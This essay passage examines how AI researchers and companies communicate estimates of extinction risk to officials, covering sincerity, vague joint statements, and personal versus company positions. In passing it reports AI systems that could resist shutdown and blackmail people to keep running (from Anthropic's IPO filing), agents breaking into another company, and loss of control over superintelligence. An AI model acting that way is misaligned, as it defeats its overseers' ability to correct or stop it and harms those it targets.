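A researcher could use this argument to justify withholding her estimate from the official. If he learns that some experts put the risk at 1% and others at 80%, he may decide that none of them knows anything and ignore the warnings they agree on.

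Moore finds John's case persuasive at first but disquieting, and says it sometimes sounds like a defence of how doctors treated patients in the 1950s. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as permitting experts to lie to sustain public trust, and rejects that position. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, applies John's arguments to science journalism and concludes they are weak.

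These arguments are weaker still when applied to p(doom). A climate scientist who keeps quiet about her colleagues' disagreements may be protecting public trust in a result that has met her field's standards. No field has agreed on standards for estimating the chance of extinction from AI, so a researcher who hides the disagreement hides most of what there is to know.

John also proposes that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking". By analogy with wishful thinking, this seems to mean saying something because it would be useful for people to believe it. Someone who believes the risk is 30% but says "about 10%" because they want a law passed looks like a clear case. So even a philosopher who denies that scientists have a basic duty of sincerity gives little support to stating a false figure.

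Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, start from a less extreme position. They think scientists have to make their knowledge understandable and usable for non-scientists while staying honest and giving estimates of its uncertainty. Their example is how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handled possible sea-level rise from disintegrating ice sheets in its Fourth Assessment (2007). The panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres for the end of the century. This range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, which scientists couldn't yet model well. The panel said so, but a planner who looked only at the range could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

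The panel had a respectable reason for leaving out what it couldn't calculate, but the omission could still falsely reassure people. A researcher who simplifies her views for an official can check whether each simplification makes the danger look larger or smaller to him. If they all make it look smaller, she probably has a motive besides brevity.

### Saving credibility for later

An unknown researcher who opens with a 30% risk estimate may never get a second meeting with a legislator's office. If she first helps the staff with a bill on deepfakes, they will know that she is competent and reasonable, and they may listen when she says what frightens her. The argument depends on this order, because she can't easily win their trust once they have dismissed her as a crank.

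Wasil thinks people in Washington were too cautious, but he accepts that some of them would lose influence, or "seriousness points", if they were fully direct. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many believed anyone who talked to policymakers about extinction would look crazy. He is unsure how true this was. A fairly prominent person in AI governance told him not to go to Washington.

When Wasil went anyway, staff were more open-minded than he had expected. Most had no firm views, and some were already worried about AI like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Wasil points out that staff wouldn't tell him if they thought he was an idiot, so he looked for more concrete signs of interest. A few offices introduced him to a total of two members of Congress, and he counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation.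 A commenter who had tried similar work in 2018 doubted that Congress was as open as Wasil thought, and said offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

ControlAI's experience is stronger evidence against caution. When its staff first showed its campaign statement to parliamentarians and their aides, they heard that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed supported the campaign, and by February 2026 over 100 did. The first ten were the hardest to persuade, and support spread faster once there were 40 or 50 supporters.

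These are the campaign's own figures about people who had agreed to meet it, and nobody offered a milder text to a similar group. We can't tell whether softer wording would have won more signatures, but the prediction that nobody would sign was clearly wrong. The statement also gives no probability, and it attributes the warning to Nobel laureates and company heads. It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, while ControlAI later argued for prohibiting superintelligence as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. Even these very blunt campaigners fitted their requests to what their audience was ready to support.

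There is now less reason to wait before talking to politicians about extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that members of Congress discussed their own fears of destruction at a roundtable on AI in April 2026. Axios reported in September that Senator Sanders was convening his colleagues for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Someone who is still holding back to protect her credibility until politicians are ready to hear about extinction may find that others have already raised it with them.

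Their trust should survive her saying "30%" if she earned it by giving good advice about deepfakes. But if she earned it by saying "10%", the official will ask what has changed, and she will have to invent a reason or admit that she gave him a false figure. Desmond describes a similar danger for experts during the COVID pandemic. They could spur people to act by playing down scientific uncertainty, but this could backfire if their statements turned out to be wrong.

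### Dividing the work between groups

One group can warn the public about extinction while another drafts legislation. An official alarmed by the first group will need someone who can write a workable clause, and Wasil found that staff took people more seriously if they brought draft legislation. A specialist who spends her career on computer chip exports isn't being dishonest. A practical proposal can also unite people whose risk estimates differ widely, which Christiano gave as one of the attractions of responsible scaling policies.

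However, the moderate group can make the blunt one look isolated, as Leahy and Alfour complained. If a blunt campaigner and a moderate one both put the risk at 30%, but the official thinks only the blunt one does, he will probably discount her figure because the moderate seems more sensible. This can happen even if the moderate says nothing false.

They can divide the work honestly if the moderate will say, "I agree with her about the danger, but my job is this bill." García Martínez says advocates must keep their message consistent for every party because lawmakers will notice if it changes. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Wasil complains, more practically, that he finds it hard to coordinate with people when he doesn't know what they believe. He also worries that people who build influence by playing the game may never use it.

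### When someone asks directly

None of these arguments applies when someone sincerely asks what the speaker fears most. Senator Blumenthal asked Sam Altman this in May 2023, and Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows how the conversation moved away from the question.

Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already described mass unemployment as perhaps his biggest nightmare and had sworn in the witnesses to tell "the whole truth". After reading out Altman's old warning, he suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect" on jobs. He then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about employment.

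Altman spent more than 300 words on the second question. He said the effect on jobs was hard to predict, that GPT-4 was a tool, not a creature, and that it was good at "tasks, not jobs". He was very optimistic about the jobs of the future. He didn't say what his biggest nightmare was, and he didn't correct the suggestion that his warning about humanity's existence might have been about employment. Blumenthal then turned to the witness from IBM, who also talked about jobs.

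Marcus's objection gave Altman a second chance to describe his fears. Altman said vaguely that he feared "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and Senator Josh Hawley turned to another subject, asking whether Altman had grown up in St Louis.

Blumenthal had asked two questions at once, and people speaking live often reply to whatever they heard last. But none of the usual reasons for moderation applied. The question was about Altman's own fears, so only he could answer it. He had plenty of time, and the senator had already raised extinction, so Altman wouldn't have seemed odd for discussing it.

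Two weeks later, as the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ noted, Altman joined hundreds of AI scientists and researchers in a public warning, the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was therefore willing to warn publicly of extinction, but he may have found it easier to sign a statement with hundreds of others than to say the same thing alone to a Senate committee.

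People who followed the hearing through the news could easily have missed the subject of extinction. CNN (2023) quoted Altman's hopes for the jobs of the future, and Capelouto (2023) opened a report for the news site Semafor with his prediction that AI would "entirely automate away some jobs". Altman could have said, "I meant extinction, and I think we can prevent it," and then talked about jobs for as long as he liked.

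## Vague wording in joint statements on AI risk

Two weeks after his Senate hearing, Altman signed a 22-word warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of other people signed it, including some who thought extinction unlikely and some who thought it probable. They could agree on the text because it leaves out how likely extinction is. Later statements have used similarly open wording, so an official who sees a researcher's name under one may learn very little about how worried she is.

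### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It gives no probability, date or policy, and doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the writers of the standard textbook on AI. No leader of Meta signed. Signatories from other fields included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

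Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, had published a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Altman didn't sign it and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Meyer's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a longer statement can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". He hoped that leaving out policies would encourage people to think of some. Another of his reasons was that a short text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

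The organisers also wanted to make the subject easier to talk about. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which says people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to "overcome this obstacle". Signatories who feared looking like cranks could now point out that Hinton had signed too.

Naming a policy can also cause trouble for years. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that opponents still use the pause letter to claim that anyone who warns about advanced AI wanted a pause in 2023 or wants one now, which is usually untrue. The 22-word statement can't be used in that way because it names no policy.

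### What a signature tells the reader

Hendrycks's estimate in 2023 was over 80% and Bengio's was about 20%. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, had estimated about a 2% chance that the current race in generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. All three could sincerely sign because signers had to agree only that the risk should be a priority.

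Suppose researchers' credences follow the December 2024 survey, with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, and every researcher with a credence of at least 1% signs such a statement. About a quarter won't sign. The rest will form three groups of roughly equal size, with credences of 1% to 10%, 10% to 25%, and above 25%. An official who knows only that a researcher signed can rule out a credence below 1%, but has to give each of the three ranges about a one in three chance. Real signatories aren't a random sample, so the official can't rely on these proportions.

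A signature is even less useful for choosing between two particular estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% would both sign, so a signature gives a reader no reason to think the signer holds the higher estimate.

A reader can't rely even on the lower limit. Two days after the launch, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had signed because he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as a danger worth taking seriously without panic. "Clearly I should have focused on the word 'extinction,'" he wrote.

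The headlines had surprised him. The New York Times reported that industry leaders were warning that AI "Poses 'Risk of Extinction'", and the BBC's headline was similar. Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) reported that, according to the statement, AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". The organisers had themselves encouraged strong readings with a press release headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk. But someone could think AI risk deserves to be a priority alongside nuclear war because governments neglect it, even if they think nuclear war is much more likely.

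Other readers guessed the opposite. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. Schneier, a signatory, agreed with them. They may have been right about many of the other signatories too, but the statement's wording doesn't show whether they were.

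### How people interpret words for probability

Sherman Kent, who later headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, ran into the same difficulty in 1951. American intelligence analysts had issued an estimate calling an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, the State Department's head of policy planning asked Kent what odds the analysts had in mind. Kent said he would put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer shook his questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

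Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the estimate. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest somewhere between. They had agreed to the same words without noticing that they disagreed about the danger. Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He called colleagues who resisted numerical scales "poets" and proposed a fixed range for each phrase, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points.

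The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later adopted a scale of this kind, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities they thought the authors had meant. The volunteers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their answers also varied with their own views on climate change.

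In 2014 the team reported that readers in samples from 24 countries, tested in 17 languages, also took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's meaning when the numbers appeared beside the words.

The 2023 statement contains no likelihood term like those Budescu's volunteers interpreted, so its readers have to supply the whole estimate. If people read AI warnings as they read climate reports, an official who puts the risk at 2% will tend to assume that the signatories mean something near that, while a frightened voter will take the same sentence as confirming her fears. These experiments didn't use warnings about AI, though, and the official may be less inclined to read his own opinion into the statement if he recognises the signatories.

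### Three later statements

In November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The Future of Life Institute launched its statement on superintelligence in October 2025. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Some of these texts contain stronger demands than others, but none gives a probability.

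| Statement | What signatories endorse | What the text leaves open, besides probability |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Making extinction risk from AI a global priority | Date, cause, policy |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Cooperating on AI risks, including possible "catastrophic" harm | Whether "catastrophic" includes extinction; any binding rule |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Who decides that the conditions are met; how to enforce the ban |
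| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | American support for developing the tools to control the speed of AI development | Whether and when to use the tools; how much to slow down |

#### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments that signed the declaration described the danger differently in their own speeches. A few days before the summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that humanity might lose control of AI completely, but only in the most unlikely and extreme cases, and that people didn't need to lose sleep over it now. On the summit's first day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued that harms already happening could also feel existential to their victims, such as an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Both governments could accept the word "catastrophic", which commits neither to a view about extinction. An official who read only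 the declaration would not have learned of this difference, though it was noticeable in the speeches.

#### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has more than 71,000 signatures. Its preamble mentions worries ranging from economic obsolescence to possible human extinction, so people can sign it without thinking much about extinction. Hardin (2026) collects some signatories' comments in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies" for advertising money, while Mark Beall urged people to listen when researchers warn of extinction.

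Signatories also disagreed about what they had asked for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "experts want to ban it". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories a coalition for a moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the word "ban", which Russell had rejected. Both descriptions are reasonable for a text that prohibits something until it is safe. Someone who expects scientists to agree on safety in five years may see it as a safety rule, and someone who expects them never to agree will see it as a permanent ban.

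Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticised the statement for being easy to sign because it left out implementation. He said any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a powerful global body to enforce it. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, also defended broad declarations, arguing that they help people discover that others share their concern, and that those people can then work on plans.

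Softer wording doesn't reliably please the people it is meant for. Ball also said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever", because the condition about proving safety was what worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed and assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

#### "Pacing the Frontier"

Ball, who had joined OpenAI by July 2026, signed "Pacing the Frontier". He said he didn't know whether or when anyone should slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. The letter warns that AI which automates AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

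Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, went through the letter clause by clause and criticised its "softpedaling". The letter opens with the hope that AI could help create a much better future and adds that this "is not guaranteed". Soares thought this was a strange way to describe a dispute between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20% and experts who put it at 90% or more. He said the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers had a similar dispute about it.

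He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers were supposed to think of models breaking out of secure systems and hacking companies, while signatories could think of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz prints the exchange in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but still defends it. He thinks a blunter text that asked for an option to "stop" would have lost many signatories, and that the organisers said about as much as they could without losing them.

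Signatories could add public comments, and these differed sharply. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, while David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Lauren Deason, also of Meta, signed but asked for much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI would mean.

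The press had to summarize all this as a single position. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found a "chilling consensus" that a slowdown may soon be necessary. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) used "slowdown plan" in its headline but explained that the plan was for use only if a slowdown became necessary. By September, state legislators were using "pace" for something more urgent. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on AI companies to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately.

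### Whether shared vagueness deceives

A joint statement is easier to defend than a researcher's own "at least 5%", which suggests that her estimate is not much higher. When the official sees her name among hundreds of others, he can tell that the signatories had to compromise on the wording. He should read the text as the minimum they all accept and expect many of them to hold stronger views. On this view, signing gives no false impression as long as the signatory accepts what the text says. O'Callahan (2026) gives that reason for signing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, and says he believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere.

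The 2023 statement probably also made some people more candid. HOLO describes it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. People who sign a vague public warning about extinction reveal more of what they think than people who say nothing.

Critics can reply that the same vagueness lets a signatory sound alarmed or mild as it suits him. Meyer thought the lack of detail must have attracted company leaders, because the statement made their technology seem powerful without committing them to anything that might restrict them. A chief executive could truthfully mention his signature to someone who accuses him of ignoring the danger, and then truthfully tell an investor that he had only called for the risk to be a priority. That possibility isn't evidence that any particular signatory has misused the statement. Whether a signatory misleads people depends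 on what he tells them later.

The purpose of the vagueness also matters. If the organisers leave out probabilities so that people with risk estimates of 2% and 80% can support the same request, they lose nothing when readers find out why. Mowshowitz could say openly that the wording was deliberately ambiguous and still recommend the letter. But if they choose a phrase so that the public will think of hacking while signatories mean extinction, the phrase no longer has that effect once the public learns what signatories mean. Soares suspects this second purpose, at least for "emerging risks". The rest of the letter is some evidence against his suspicion, since a drafter who wanted to keep the public calm would probably not have mentioned systems that nobody can control.

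The reaction to the joint statement in 2023 doesn't suggest that its wording kept people calm. Headline writers made it sound stronger, so Schneier came across as much more worried than he was. The text exaggerated his view, but it understated that of Hendrycks, whose estimate was above 80%, if readers took it to mean a small chance that deserved precautions. Because the same sentence can do both, it is hard to call the sentence itself honest or dishonest.

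Kent's colleagues unintentionally gave the State Department the wrong idea, and they had also misunderstood one another. The same can happen to people who sign a warning about AI if each assumes that the others read it the same way. Schneier learned from the newspapers that others had read the statement he signed differently, and concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

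### Adding a personal statement

Signatories could avoid most of these misunderstandings by publishing their own views beside the joint text, as some did in 2026. Hadfield and Edwards-Appell explained what they meant by signing in comments on the same website. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked in his comment to a detailed essay on his views about restraining AI.

Only 70 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, about 6%, left a comment. Readers can't assume these comments represent the other signatories' views, because people with strong or unusual views may be the most likely to comment. Another 267 people signed anonymously, which protects employees but prevents readers from asking them what they meant.

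A personal statement may also reach the wrong people. Schneier corrected the record within two days, but his blog's readers weren't necessarily the people who had seen the headlines. He also corrected only his own position, so a reader who had counted him among hundreds of experts warning of extinction still couldn't tell how many others had been wrongly counted.

The comments can be vague too. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that most industry leaders see an "uncomfortably high probability" of things going terribly wrong. One reader might take that to mean 5% and another 50%. Budescu's results suggest that putting a number next to the words would help. Organisers could invite each signatory to give an estimate, with a defined outcome and time frame.

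If a joint statement listed each signatory's estimate by name, some people might refuse to sign, especially company executives, and newspapers might report the disagreement instead of the warning. Collecting the estimates privately and publishing only their distribution would have fewer drawbacks. Readers would then know that the estimates ranged from, say, 2% to 80%, but not who gave which estimate.

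An official who is talking to one signatory can ask her for her own estimate. If she answers "I signed the statement", she is using the statement's vague wording to avoid a question about her own opinion. She could say instead, "I signed it, and I think the chance is about 30%. Some of the others would say 2%."

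## Personal estimates and company positions

An official who hears a researcher at an AI company put the risk at 30% may take that as the company's estimate. If the company says its products are safe, the official may assume the researcher agrees. The company also has a stake in what the official concludes, which gives the official a reason to distrust both the company and the researcher. All three problems caused confusion in September 2026, after one Anthropic employee resigned and another gave a risk estimate.

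### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many OpenAI staff didn't understand the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic did, but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

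Coxon expected people to suspect a marketing stunt and denied that it was one. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have had to stay for six to keep any of his shares. He also said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he was afraid of what it would do as the pressure grew.

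Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied within hours. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes his post, which begins "Jacob is correct here, we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that at over 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

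Hubinger introduced the 10% figure with "I personally think", so he was clearly giving his own estimate. But he had just written "we really do earnestly believe" without saying whether "we" meant Anthropic, its safety researchers or AI developers in general. A hurried reader could easily attribute the figure to Anthropic, and Financial Express took care to explain that the company hadn't officially assigned any such probability to extinction.

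A third researcher, Samuel Marks, leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him beside the company's response that it builds "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may well be true, but a company with the strongest safeguards in its industry can still expect them to fail. An official who read only the company's response wouldn't have learned what Marks and Hubinger believed.

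Many commentators saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated advertisement. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning while other AI researchers backed it. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had given too little detail, but thought Hubinger's quick agreement showed how serious the matter was. Hubinger's words carried that weight because of his job, which is also why critics such as Gold object to his attaching a number to them.

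Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September. According to Axios, he wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". "Meaningful risk" is vague, but Christiano also gave numerical estimates of the risk that month.

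A personal view is harder to separate from a company's position when the speaker helps to run the company. A board member or chief executive can say that he speaks only for himself, but an official may reasonably ask what he is doing about the risk in that role. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. It is hard to name anyone whose estimate would better represent the company's view.

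### A low risk now and 10% within a decade

Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger later said the risk from existing models was "low". This is consistent with his first post, which was about different systems. Coxon drew the same distinction on CNN. According to Zeteo, he said he was scared of people using AI to "make itself more intelligent", not of what today's models can do.

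Both statements can be true. Suppose, for example, that the chance of AI killing everyone is 0.01% this year and doubles every year.

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| 7 | 0.64% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 5.12% | 9.9% |

A company could be right to call its newest model low risk in each of the first few years of a decade, and an employee could also be right to put the risk for the whole decade at 10%. Both are possible if over half of the risk comes in the last year, from models that nobody has built yet.

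An official who hears only "low" may assume that the risk will stay the same. If it stayed at 0.01% a year, the total over ten years would be about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the employee's figure. The official would then be badly wrong about what the employee expects, despite having heard nothing false.

A risk rating for one model also leaves out the risk from other companies' models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes Anthropic's warning to investors that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures. Hubinger's 10% estimate includes the risk from whatever those companies build.

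Whether "our latest model is low risk" misleads someone therefore depends on what they are trying to decide. It is a good answer for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model this year, but a poor one for an official drafting a law meant to last ten years. If the company's lobbyist knows the official will take it as a forecast, giving only that answer is softening. Someone who hears only "10%" may make the opposite mistake and think the chatbot on their phone could kill them.

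An employee can prevent both mistakes in a few seconds by saying, "The models on sale now are low risk. I'm worried about what we and our competitors will build in the next ten years, and I think there's a more than 10% chance that it kills everyone. That's my own estimate, not the company's."

Outsiders can partly check the "low" rating by testing the model, which is an advantage over the forecast, since nobody can yet test a model from 2035. But they need access to the model to do this. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security organisations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. An official in London who heard that this model was low risk would have had to rely more heavily on the company's word.

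### What other employees said

At the end of September, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published video interviews with current and former employees of AI companies on frominside.ai. Reuters had early access, and The Standard published its report. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

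Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, the Czech technology site SMARTmania reports. "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct," he told Reuters. Irving is now chief scientist of a nonprofit, so he doesn't need a lab's approval to say this. He also thinks the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down, since any of them "could just stop unilaterally". A current employee would probably find it harder to say that on camera than to give a percentage for the risk.

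Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't a representative sample. It found them through its own contacts, those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. By the time of SMARTmania's report, it had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Only one of the 12 people had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. The interviews are good evidence of what Nanda and Irving believe, but like surveys of researchers, they can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

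Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers that they should certainly distrust what she said, because the lab pays her. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* calls this the most honest answer on the site to the suspicion of marketing. The answer is candid, but viewers can't tell from it which way to correct for her salary. A lab might want its staff to make its work sound momentous, or to avoid frightening customers.

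Other employees think the warnings are baseless. The BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, Mesazhi's Albanian summary of its report. Some answered questions about extinction with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it came with little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

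Rishub Jain, who founded an AI safety research company after seven years at DeepMind, gave a different reason for the mockery. He said people in the industry had discussed the idea that AI would kill everyone for many years, and it hadn't first occurred to them the previous week. Someone who laughs at a headline for that reason may still put the risk at 10%.

The BBC's sceptics are no more representative than Palisade's volunteers, but their views suggest that Coxon's "the people building AI" and Hubinger's "we" are too broad. They also make it harder to claim that companies hide what they believe. If some of a company's staff say 50% and others laugh at the question, the company has no single belief to hide, though it could still tell an official roughly how widely its staff disagree.

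### The risks in Anthropic's share offering

At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires publishing a prospectus that describes the main risks to investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it.

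At the end of September, Reuters and other outlets saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing that said advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) counted 80 pages of risks out of 261, and fewer than 50 on the business's performance. Anthropic filed the 335-page public version on 26 October. The wording about existential risks is still there, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also says in the filing that models could "resist shutdown" and blackmail people to keep running.

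This is as official as a company's position gets, and in it Anthropic concedes much of what Hubinger wrote. But "could pose" gives no probability, and neither do the joint statements. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, whereas listing an unlikely one does little harm, so lawyers tend to list everything. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS that long lists are normal. An official should conclude from the 93 pages only that Anthropic's lawyers thought it unwise to leave out extinction, not that its directors think extinction is likely.

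The filing may still be better evidence than a blog post. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that existential risk was "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, because it set the company apart from its rivals. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct downside for the sender and nobody can check it. Officers and directors can end up in court over a prospectus they sign, so they have more reason to word it carefully. But this doesn't give them a reason to add the number that the official lacks.

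The warning may also put buyers off. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that investors should worry less about humanity than about whether misbehaving models will stop the company from growing. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* points out that Anthropic presents itself in the same document as well placed to deal with the danger. A reader who believes both the warning and this claim has a reason to buy the shares.

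### Reasons to understate and to overstate

Companies have reasons to play the danger down, since customers may not want a product whose makers fear it and officials may restrict it. Coxon has said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private, which fits this motive. So does Altman's vague answer when senators asked for his worst fear. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Reuters that many former colleagues had contacted him privately with their worries since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. But Coxon and Kokotajlo both campaign for more caution, and neither has named the people involved.

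Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the risk. A technology that could end the world sounds powerful, and therefore valuable. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the extinction scenarios "sci-fi". He thinks they tempt the labs because they help to recruit "certain types of folks", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that critics see either hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development. It adds that the labs work with models weeks before anyone else sees them, so some of their alarm may come from things the public can't yet judge.

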